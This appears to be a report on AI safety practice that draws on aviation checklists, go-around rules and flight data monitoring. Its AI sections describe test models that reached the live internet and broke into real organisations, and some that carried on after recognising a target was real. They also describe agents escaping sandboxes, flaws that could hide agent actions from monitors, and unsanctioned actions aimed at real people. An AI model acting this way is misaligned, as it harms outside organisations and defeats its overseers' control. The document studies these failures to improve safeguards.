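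### Surgery as a test of whether checklists transfer

Surgery provides the best-known evidence on whether checklists work outside aviation. In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues published a study of a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. Surgical teams paused before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating theatre. At each pause they confirmed items aloud, such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether they had given antibiotics.

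The researchers compared 3,733 operations before the checklist with 3,955 afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes or from staff knowing that researchers were watching.

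David Urbach and colleagues found a much smaller effect in 2014, after Ontario had told its hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. They used health records from 101 hospitals to compare about 109,000 operations in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with about 106,000 in the three months after. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but chance could explain both changes.

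Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued that the Ontario teams had probably not used the checklist properly. The hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but nobody had watched the operations to confirm it. The eight hospitals in the first study had volunteered, received training and worked with a research team. Patients in Ontario were also less likely to die to begin with, which left less room for improvement, and three months may have been too short for staff to change how they worked.

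The two results conflict less than they appear to. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so they rule out a halving of deaths but not a smaller, worthwhile benefit. In 2015, Arvid Haugen and colleagues published a trial at two Norwegian hospitals that had a stronger design because it introduced the checklist to departments in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations, but the fall in deaths was small enough to be due to chance. Checklists can therefore work outside aviation, but requiring people to use them may lead them to fill in the forms and change little else.

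### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. In six runs, a Claude model had reached the internet and gained access to a real organisation's systems. The incidents affected three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

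All six runs used test environments from Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for developers. The model had to find a piece of hidden information by breaking into fictional computers. Anthropic's instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the model did have internet access, and neither company knew it.

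Like a pilot's answer of "set" from memory, the instructions stated what the people running the test expected to be true. Nobody had checked them against the test machine, and the models relied on them. Claude Mythos 5 recognised early on that its action would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, and carried on. An unreleased research model reached the same conclusion and stopped, but only after it had gained access.

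Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, the company blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave a Meta model internet access. Mann identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* and cited an unnamed source who said that it had also changed the other company's internal systems. Huo (2026) described Meta's statement as brief and vague in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*.

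Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, again during a test that Irregular ran (Willison, 2026).

| Case | Set-up | Check before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Live internet access, and a fictional company with the same name as a real website | Try to reach an outside address from the test machine, and look up every invented name |
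| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Live internet access, including to a public software registry | Try to reach outside addresses, including public registries |
| Anthropic, research model (one run) | Live internet access, and no stated limits on where to search | Try to reach an outside address, and confirm that the instructions list the permitted targets |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Live internet access through a misconfiguration | Try to reach an outside address |
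| Google, Gemini | A test run by Irregular | Try to reach an outside address, which would have caught the problem if the cause was the same |

Before the model starts, someone can try to connect to the internet from the machine it will use, and not begin the run if the attempt succeeds. This check would have caught all of Anthropic's incidents and probably Meta's. Anthropic listed careful validation of all internet access before testing among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It also thought the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. The connection test is the stronger protection because it doesn't depend on how a model interprets its instructions.

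Aviation's experience suggests that a checklist entry on internet access should record the result of a test, such as the addresses tried, the time and the refusal. If the entry is only a box marked "internet access: none", someone may tick it from memory. The developer and the testing company could each run the test, as two pilots both look at the landing gear lights. They would also need to repeat it after any change to the environment, just as crews check the flaps again after a change of runway.

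Nobody could do this by hand for 141,006 runs, so software would have to do it and block any run that failed the check. Electronic checklists on newer airliners already sense the position of some controls. But crews of Boeing 777s have rolled onto the runway with the flaps retracted because an interruption had left the wrong checklist on the screen. The 787 now displays the take-off checklist automatically when the aircraft nears the end of its planned runway. An automatic connection test could similarly miss a fault if it ran on a different machine from the one the model used.

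In the break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). A test before the run would not have stopped this because the environment would have appeared closed, so the developer also needed to monitor the agent while it worked.

Sceptics in the AI safety community object more broadly that checklists suit work people already understand, such as flying an airliner, and that AI research is mostly not like that. They expect AI companies to adopt expensive procedures that don't fit, carry them out for show, and so create the normalisation of deviance that the procedures were meant to prevent. Ontario's near-perfect compliance figures show that this worry is reasonable.

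The objection is strongest for questions that nobody knows how to answer yet, such as whether a model is hiding what it can do, because a list can't tell researchers what to look for. But setting up a test environment is routine work that developers and their contractors repeat thousands of times, and questions such as whether a machine can reach the internet have definite answers. A short list of such questions would be quick to use, and a failed item would give a clear reason to stop.

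### Audit checklists and agents that follow procedures

AI companies had considered checklists before these incidents. In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, several of them at Google, proposed a procedure for auditing AI systems internally before release, drawing on practice in aerospace, medical devices and finance. Its checklist listed the documents that the product team should have produced, such as a description of the training data. Auditors would confirm that these documents existed before they began testing. This check helps auditors find missing work, but it would not have detected a live connection if the documents described the environment as closed.

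A developer can also give written procedures to the agent itself. An agent doesn't get tired, but it can skip a step or choose the wrong tool. SOP-Bench, a set of more than 1,800 tasks that Amazon researchers published in June 2025, tested agents on procedures from ten industries. One common agent design completed 27% of the tasks on average, and another completed 48%. When agents had many more tools than the job needed, they called a wrong one nearly every time. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these rates are a baseline and do not describe today's agents.

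An agent that can complete a task may not do so consistently. In 2024 Shunyu Yao and colleagues published τ-bench, in which agents had to serve simulated customers while following a company's written policy. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved fewer than half of the tasks. In the retail tasks, its chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts was below 25%.

Small error rates add up over long procedures. If an agent performs each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 50-step procedure without an error only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). At 99.9% per step, the figure rises to 95%. Checking the critical steps with separate software can therefore help even if the agent is good at following instructions.

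To follow a procedure, an agent must also know which instruction takes priority when instructions conflict. The OpenAI model that posted its results to GitHub was following the test's public instructions, but it violated the more specific instruction to use only Slack. A benchmark that gives an agent one clear procedure would not reveal that problem.

### Checking procedures by machine

In air traffic control, software can check whether people have followed a procedure. When a controller tells a crew to descend, the pilot must read the instruction back, and the aircraft must then descend. Luvini, Longo and colleagues built a monitor that compares the radio conversation with what the aircraft does (*Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, 2026).

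Speech recognition turns the radio call into text, and a language model extracts the instruction, the aircraft and the assigned altitude. The system combines these with tracking data in a time-stamped record, then checks the record against rules written in temporal logic, a mathematical notation for the order and timing of events. The rule for reading back an instruction has the form

**G**(instruction → **F**≤30 readback)

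**G** means the rule applies at every point in the record, and **F**≤30 means the readback must come within 30 seconds. If the controller speaks at second 0 and the pilot reads the instruction back at second 8, the crew has complied. If the pilot hasn't answered by second 20, the monitor reports no violation yet, because the pilot still has 10 seconds. The researchers chose the 30-second limit, since the international rules don't set one.

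A different form covers actions that need permission first:

¬landing **W** clearance

A flight may not land until it receives clearance, and a flight that never lands has broken no rule. If the monitor finds a violation, it reports which rule was broken and the events that led to the finding, so a controller can check the result.

The researchers reviewed three busy hours of traffic at an airport near Pittsburgh without seeing the monitor's output and found 12 violations, mostly involving readbacks. The best version of the monitor had a recall of 0.92, a precision of 0.79 and a combined (F1) score of 0.85, which corresponds to catching 11 of the 12 violations with three false alarms. With so few violations, one more miss would have noticeably lowered recall. Letting the same language model reason before answering made it slower and reduced recall to 0.58.

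The monitor was also correct in all 1,495 artificial cases, which the researchers made by altering real events, for example by removing a readback. They built those cases around the monitor's own rules, so the perfect score shows that the software applies the rules correctly, but not that it would interpret a noisy radio call correctly.

Researchers then tested the monitor by replaying two accidents from the official reports. Before the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, one aircraft kept descending although its collision-avoidance system had told the crew to climb. In the replay, the monitor flagged this 31 seconds before impact. In the replay of Comair flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway in Kentucky in 2006, it flagged the take-off 19 seconds before the crash. Controllers have not yet used the system at work, so it is unknown whether they could have acted on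 such warnings in time.

The same approach may suit AI agents better than radio traffic. Software can already read tool calls, so the monitor would not have to interpret speech. A developer could write the pre-run check as ¬start **W** isolated, meaning that no run may start until a connection test has shown that the machine is isolated. Unlike an air traffic monitor, the software could block the start as well as report it. The record of "isolated" would have to come from an actual connection attempt. If the software copied it from a configuration file, the monitor would approve a run even if the machine had a live connection.

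## Rules for stopping: abandoned landings and paused AI development

A connection test can stop a run before it starts, but stopping is harder when the work is nearly finished, as when an approach goes wrong a minute before landing. Airlines therefore set limits in advance and tell crews to abandon the landing if the aircraft is outside them. AI developers have also written stopping rules, and in the summer and autumn of 2026 OpenAI halted parts of its work on new models.

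### The stabilised approach

In a stabilised approach, the aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed and set up for landing, so the pilot flying needs to make only small corrections. Airlines' limits vary, but the ones below are typical. VREF is the reference landing speed, which crews work out from the aircraft's weight.

| What the crew checks | Typical limit |
|---|---|
| Speed | No slower than VREF and no more than 20 knots above it |
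| Descent rate | No more than 1,000 feet per minute |
| Path | Within one dot (a mark on the landing display) of the correct path, both sideways and vertically |
| Configuration | Landing gear down and flaps set for landing |
| Engine power | Suitable for holding the approach speed |
| Preparation | Briefings and checklists complete |

Under Flight Safety Foundation guidelines from 2000, the aircraft must be within these limits by 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud, or by 500 feet in clear weather. If it isn't, or later drifts outside them, the crew should go around, which means adding power, climbing away and trying again.

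Figures in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) help explain why the checks start so high. At 140 knots on a normal descent path, an aircraft covers 1.67 nautical miles between 1,000 and 500 feet, which takes about 43 seconds. With gear and flaps out, it loses 10 to 20 knots per nautical mile, so it can slow by about 25 knots over that distance. A crew 25 knots too fast at 1,000 feet can still reach the target speed by 500 feet, but a crew 50 knots too fast can't.

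During take-off, stopping can be more dangerous than continuing. Before each flight the crew works out V1, the highest speed at which the pilot can start braking and still stop on the runway. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot brakes, but if it fails above V1, the pilot takes off anyway, because the aircraft can climb on its remaining power but might not be able to stop before the end of the runway. Calculating V1 beforehand means nobody has to weigh the two dangers while the aircraft is accelerating.

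### How often crews go around

About 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews go around in only about 3% of those, according to Blajev and Curtis. At the higher figure, 4,000 of every 100,000 approaches would be unstable, and crews would go around in about 120 of them and land in the other 3,880. A couple of airlines told the project team that their crews comply nearly every time. If they are right, the low rate elsewhere isn't inevitable.

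Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around (abandoning a landing and climbing away) could prevent 54% of all accidents. They multiply the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (65%) by the share of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, that a go-around could have avoided (83%). The estimate is probably too high, since some landing accidents are not excursions and go-arounds cause accidents too. In just over half of the landing excursions, the approach was stable and the problem arose only during the landing itself, so a check at 500 feet would not have caught it.

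The project's researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots to find out why crews continue unstable approaches. Some pilots had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the previous five years, and the researchers randomly chose which event each of them described.

| | Pilots describing a go-around | Pilots describing a landing |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 knots above VREF | 58% | 63% |
| Descending faster than 1,000 feet per minute | 47% | 47% |
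| Off the correct path | 70% | 49% |
| Wind shear | 20% | 13% |
| Average rating of the instability as risky or unmanageable (1 to 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Average agreement that they should have decided differently (1 to 6) | 1.43 | 4.15 |

Speeds and descent rates were similar in the two groups, but the pilots who landed had perceived much less risk. This was partly justified, because they were less often off the flight path or in difficult winds. Across the whole survey, 56% of pilots describing a go-around remembered someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those describing a landing.

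Pilots who landed from an unstable approach said their own experience had influenced them most and company pressure had hardly mattered. Only 4% said their company reprimands pilots for going around, but fewer than half (45%) said it reprimands them for landing from an unstable approach. They also tended to find the criteria unrealistic. These answers rely on memory, and a pilot who landed without trouble may remember the approach as safer than it seemed at the time.

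Many airline managers did not know how rarely crews complied. In a separate survey of 128 managers, 34 estimated the industry's compliance rate, and their average estimate was 20%. Many flight data programmes report an approach only if it breaks more than one limit, although most airlines' policies require a go-around if it breaks even one.

### Plan continuation bias

People tend to stick with a plan even when changed circumstances call for a new one. Psychologists call this plan continuation bias. In a 2006 article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, Berman and Dismukes reported finding it in at least nine of 19 airline accidents they had studied.

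In March 2000, Southwest Airlines flight 1455 began its final approach to Burbank, California, too high and too fast. At 1,000 feet the Boeing 737 was more than 50 knots too fast and descending at over three times the desired rate. The ground-proximity warning sounded repeatedly. The first officer could see that the approach was outside the limits but said nothing, because the captain was already doing all he could to correct it. The aircraft landed at 182 knots, broke through a fence, crossed a street and stopped near a service station. Two passengers were seriously injured.

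Berman and Dismukes think almost any experienced pilot in that position could have made a similar mistake. Correcting a bad approach takes up the attention pilots need to judge whether the correction is working. Going around is also sure to lose time and fuel, while continuing carries only a tiny chance of disaster, and people often prefer the gamble. Each safe landing then makes the next gamble seem more reasonable, and the deviation becomes normal.

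A limit fixed in advance makes the decision easier, because the crew only has to compare a reading with a number. Berman and Dismukes therefore wanted airlines to treat the criteria as hard rules rather than guidelines.

### Changing the criteria

Blajev and Curtis wanted airlines to set compliance targets and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. They also thought the rule itself needed changing.

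| Height above the airport | Guidelines from 2000 | Proposal from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | In cloud, go around unless fully stable | Have gear and flaps set for landing, or continue only if the aircraft can be stable by 500 feet |
| 500 feet | In clear weather, go around unless fully stable | Be fully stable, or continue only if the aircraft can be stable by 300 feet |
| 300 feet | No separate gate for a straight-in approach | Go around without hesitation unless fully stable |

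Crews report that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding an aircraft limit. Ordering a go-around from a slightly fast approach at 1,000 feet may therefore add more risk than it removes. Pilots who recognise this are less likely to follow the rule when it matters.

The lower gate still leaves some room to recover. In Blajev and Curtis's worst case, the aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute with its engines idling. If the engines take eight seconds to deliver enough power to climb, the aircraft drops another 200 feet (1,500 ÷ 60 × 8), which leaves 100 feet.

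Other parts of the proposal were stricter. It cut the speed margin from 20 knots to 10 and required the pilot monitoring to announce at every gate whether the aircraft met the standard. Pilots who speak only when something is wrong may stay silent because they haven't noticed the problem, so requiring a call every time makes silence a warning.

The proposal is compatible with Berman and Dismukes's advice as long as the 300-foot rule has no exceptions. The project's reviewers wanted airlines to try the proposal before the Foundation adopted it, so the report has no evidence that crews would comply more often.

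### Capability thresholds

Most AI developers' stopping rules are based on capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might become able to do. The developer promises to strengthen safeguards once a model can do one of these things, and to halt if the safeguards aren't good enough. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting both development and deployment in all three company policies it compared.

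A good landing limit is measurable, set beforehand and binding, and the pilot who acts on it faces no penalty. AI thresholds are weakest on measurement. OpenAI has used its Preparedness Framework since December 2023 to decide which safeguards a model needs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*, a model reaches the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

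Capability tests also give one-sided evidence. If a model breaks into a protected system, it has the capability, but if it fails, the testers may not have found the right way to prompt it. An airspeed reading, by contrast, is informative whether it is above or below the limit. OpenAI acted cautiously in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements before making a final assessment.

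OpenAI had set this threshold well beforehand, but it is less clear how far the rule was binding. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level while it worked out further safeguards. But Astra training and evaluations that met the new requirements, which OpenAI wrote itself, continued. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company also plans to rewrite the framework. Revising a poor rule is reasonable, and the Flight Safety Foundation's project did the same. But OpenAI was rewriting its rules while a model was waiting for release, whereas an airline changes its criteria between flights.

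That wait put pressure on OpenAI. Sam Altman said the company needed "a little longer" to make Astra available safely, "but hopefully not too long", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*.

A newer rule at OpenAI is closer to a go-around, because doubt leads to a halt, as it should on an approach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained what happens to someone who halts an expensive run over a false alarm. Airlines' experience suggests that the treatment of that person matters, and that OpenAI should also count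 how often its teams obey the rule.

### What OpenAI halted and restarted

OpenAI halted several kinds of work between July and September 2026.

| When | What OpenAI halted | Reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Frontier model runs in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face break-in | Work resumed case by case under new controls |
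| August | Astra work below the new security standard | Possible Critical cyber capability | Work resumed as each task met the standard |
| August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | To secure research environments and extend monitoring | Training resumed after two weeks |
| August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | To gather more evidence that the model would behave as intended | The run started on 28 August |
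| 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A model in training had reached the internet | Work resumed on 1 October |
| September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | OpenAI later published a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its actual behaviour, whereas a capability threshold is based on what a model could do. A limit on behaviour may be easier to measure. For example, a developer could count out-of-scope actions and set an alarm level, as in a cumulative sum. The Wall Street Journal's report of the decision, relayed by Reuters, included no indication that OpenAI had set such a level in advance.

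Before resuming work in October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, broke out of sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use without being detected by its monitors. It also barred internet access during training.

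These were sensible conditions, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a specific test it had to pass, and it judged its own readiness. On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research reported vulnerabilities they had found in an earlier pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

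### A safety case before training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that safety cases should come before further training of frontier models, the most capable ones. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

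OpenAI's proposal would change what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under a capability threshold, training continues until there are signs that a model is dangerous, whereas the proposal would make training wait until the developer had argued convincingly that it was safe enough to go ahead. Similarly, the landing rule requires a crew to go around at the final gate unless the aircraft meets every limit.

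A safety case written before training has to describe a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer can use evidence from earlier models, smaller training runs and tests of the sandbox, but a larger model may behave differently. The developer would also write the case after committing staff, money and computing power to the run, when plan continuation bias is likely to be strong. An outside reviewer with the power to reject the case would help with the bias but would have the same limited evidence.

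### Whether competition makes the rules unstable

Anthropic once promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its stated reason was that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued without them. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

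Anthropic's reasoning resembles the V1 rule because in both cases stopping can be more dangerous than continuing. But V1 comes from tests and calculations that the crew can't alter during take-off. Nobody can calculate how much danger a competitor's lead would add, and the company making that judgement benefits from continuing.

An example shows why a promise to pause might not last. Suppose two developers each choose whether to pause. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each developer does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and each gets 1.

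Now suppose that a developer who continues alone gets only 2, because a serious accident would hurt it too. Pausing is now the better choice if each developer expects the other to pause (3 instead of 2), though continuing is still better if each expects the other to continue (1 instead of 0). A joint pause can therefore last, as long as each developer can see that the other has stopped. Much of the disagreement about pauses is about which version is closer to reality.

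OpenAI's halts are evidence against the strongest form of the competition argument. The company paused important work without waiting for its competitors and still released Astra in September. The halts caused what it called "great cost and delays" to research, and its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. But its training pauses lasted only 11 days and two weeks, so they can't show whether a company would keep to a six-month pause.

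Outside evaluators could give competitors the assurance they need in the second version of the example. METR and Redwood Research have shown that outsiders can find weaknesses in a developer's controls. To make a joint pause credible, evaluators would also need continuing access to several companies and permission to report if one restarted development.

Companies could also agree to pause together. Airlines agreed not to compete on safety, but a go-around takes minutes and some fuel, while a halt in training can delay a developer by weeks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October 2026, calls for collective action among developers, backed by government measures that change their incentives and help monitor what they do. The company promised to follow with concrete proposals for pacing.

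A law can bind companies that would not agree voluntarily, at least within one jurisdiction. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices align with that law and with the European Union's code of practice. However, the California law lets developers choose most of their own thresholds and change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons. A company may be fined for breaking a published promise to pause, but it can withdraw the promise first.

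## Reviewing data from routine operation

An airline can count its unstable approaches because its aircraft record every approach. Flight data monitoring, which US airlines call flight operational quality assurance (FOQA), is the routine analysis of these recordings. It lets an airline find hazards on flights that landed normally, without waiting for an accident or for a pilot to report a mistake.

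### From a recording to a changed procedure

A modern airliner records hundreds of values throughout a flight, such as speed, height, pitch, engine power and flap position, many of them at least once a second. After the flight, the airline copies the recording and uses software to check it against a list of event definitions. Each definition describes a deviation and the part of the flight where it matters, usually with two or three levels of severity. For example, flying 5 knots below the target speed for several seconds on final approach might count as a low-severity event, 10 knots as medium and 15 knots as high.

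The UK aviation regulator's guide *Monitoring Matters* (CAA, 2013) describes a landing approach that passed through all three of those levels. In September 2007 the automatic thrust on a Boeing 737 disconnected on the way into Bournemouth, and neither pilot noticed the warning light. The speed had fallen to 125 knots, 10 below the target, when the captain called "speed" and took control. He began a go-around at 110 knots, but the aircraft pitched up to 44 degrees and stalled at 82 knots before the crew recovered. If the pilots had noticed at 130 knots and added thrust, they would have landed normally and perhaps forgotten about it. The recording would still contain a low-severity event, and the airline could learn from a rise in such events across its fleet that crews were losing track of the automatic thrust.

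An analyst checks the serious events before anyone acts on them, because a faulty sensor or a wrong landing weight can produce a false one. If an event is real but its cause is unclear, a gatekeeper asks the crew what happened and passes on the answer without naming them. The gatekeeper is usually a pilot whom both the airline and the union trust, and is often the only person allowed to match a flight to names. Managers see totals, such as events per 1,000 approaches.

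Suppose crews are too high and fast on 60 of 2,000 approaches to one runway (3%), compared with 1% elsewhere. The gatekeeper calls the crews and learns that controllers there keep aircraft high until late in the approach. The airline teaches its crews to slow down earlier on that approach and asks air traffic control to change its practice. If crews are too high and fast on 24 of the next 2,000 approaches (1.2%), the changes probably helped.

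Flight data can't show what the pilots saw or said. The CAA therefore suggested that airlines classify pilots' written reports using a standard set of causes, so that analysts could compare the reports with the recorded events. Airlines also put trained observers in the cockpit's spare seat, or jumpseat. Berman sat there on the 60 flights where he counted checklist deviations. An observer can notice a pilot answering a checklist without looking, which the flight data doesn't record. But observers can cover only a few flights, and the crew knows they are there.

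A hazard may also be too rare for one airline to notice, especially at an airport the airline seldom uses. In the United States, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) has combined data from many airlines since 2007. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data. An airline can compare its event rates with the average but can't look up a named competitor's rates.

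All three sources feed the airline's safety management system, mainly the part called safety assurance, which checks whether measures against hazards work. Assurance can uncover a new hazard, but deciding what to do about it is the role of a separate part, risk management. The other two parts are safety policy, which states who is accountable, and safety promotion, which covers training and communication.

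### Whether it lowers risk

There is little direct evidence that flight data monitoring prevents accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, has required it on larger airliners since 2005, which left few airlines without it for comparison. It is voluntary in the US, but the airlines that volunteer may be better run anyway. Accidents are also too rare to measure the effect at a single airline. At the recent world rate of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, an airline with 500,000 flights a year would expect one about every 11 years, so it would take decades to see whether its risk had halved.

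Airlines mostly measure precursors to accidents rather than accidents themselves. If a precursor becomes less common after a change in training, the change probably worked, though its effect on accidents depends on how closely the two are linked. A monitoring programme clearly isn't enough on its own. Many airlines were already monitoring flight data when Blajev and Curtis found that crews landed from about 97% of unstable approaches, and many managers didn't know it.

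### The January 2025 collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The jet was approaching runway 33. A helicopter route along the Potomac River passed at most 75 feet below that approach, according to KIOS's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026). An instrument failure had probably led the helicopter's pilots to think they were 100 feet lower than they were, an error larger than the separation between the two paths.

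In its preliminary report from March 2025, the NTSB counted how often airliners and helicopters came close to each other near Reagan National Airport between October 2021 and December 2024.

| | Number | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial take-offs and landings | About 944,000 | |
| Airliner and helicopter less than 1 nautical mile apart and less than 400 feet apart in height | About 15,200 | 13 a day |
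| Less than 1,500 feet apart and less than 200 feet apart in height | 85 | One every two weeks |

Flying's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’ at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair* described the larger group as near misses. That term is probably too strong, since controllers could let pilots keep their distance by sight, and many of these aircraft would have passed each other as intended. The 85 closest cases were a much clearer warning. The exact numbers are uncertain. Price (2026) told the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that later estimates conflicted with the first ones, which came from ASIAS.

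The FAA had all this information before the crash. "The data was in their own systems," said Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB. According to CNN's *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC* (2026), the board's statement of probable cause included the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review routes and available data regularly, and its failure to act on recommendations. Homendy said the agency was supposed to evaluate helicopter routes every year but had produced no evidence of doing so recently.

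Controllers at the airport had also warned of the danger repeatedly, but managers overruled them, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say*. Investigators thought the controllers had probably become desensitised to close calls, as happens in normalisation of deviance. The Army knew even less, because it had no flight data monitoring for its helicopters and didn't log close calls around the airport.

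According to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*, the FAA had no simple definition of a close call, and Homendy was still urging it to write one a year after the crash. A definition with a limit might have forced a decision. If the 85 cases were spread evenly, there were six or seven every three months. At that rate, a rule requiring a review of the route after three cases in a quarter would have applied more than three years before the collision.

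Officials changed the helicopter routes within weeks of the crash. The FAA has since acted on such data. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said it temporarily reduced operations after its safety team identified controller workload as a growing risk. But in September 2026 the NTSB rated the FAA's responses to 11 of the board's 33 recommendations as unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The National Academies review of November 2026 called for stronger safety oversight and a full assessment of how much traffic the airport can handle (Ryan, 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

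### What an AI developer would count

A developer could define events for agents much as airlines do for flights. The table gives some possible definitions.

| Event | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | Tries an address outside the task and fails | Reaches it | Changes something there |
| Credentials | Searches for credentials it wasn't given | Uses one to read data | Uses one to change or delete data |
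| Instructions | Takes an unrequested step that is easy to undo | Ignores a stated limit | Gets around a control that has blocked it |

Software could pick out many of these events from tool calls and network logs. But it often takes judgement to decide whether a step was within the user's instructions, so a model or a person would have to check that.

The developer also has to decide what to divide the count by. Airlines can divide by the number of flights or approaches, because one flight or approach is fairly similar to the next, but one agent run may last a minute and another a day. A rate per run would make long tasks look worse, so the developer would also need a rate per hour or per tool call.

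Rates per model response, or completion, can look misleadingly small. According to hugobowne's summary in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and completions were independent, about 5% of long tasks with 500 completions each would contain at least one attempt.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

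AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, contains one of the few counts of unsanctioned agent actions from which a rate can be calculated. In July, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, according to the report, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
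|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse in cyberattacks. Nobody had told the agents to use the internet only for the task, or not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going outside its scope. However, agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

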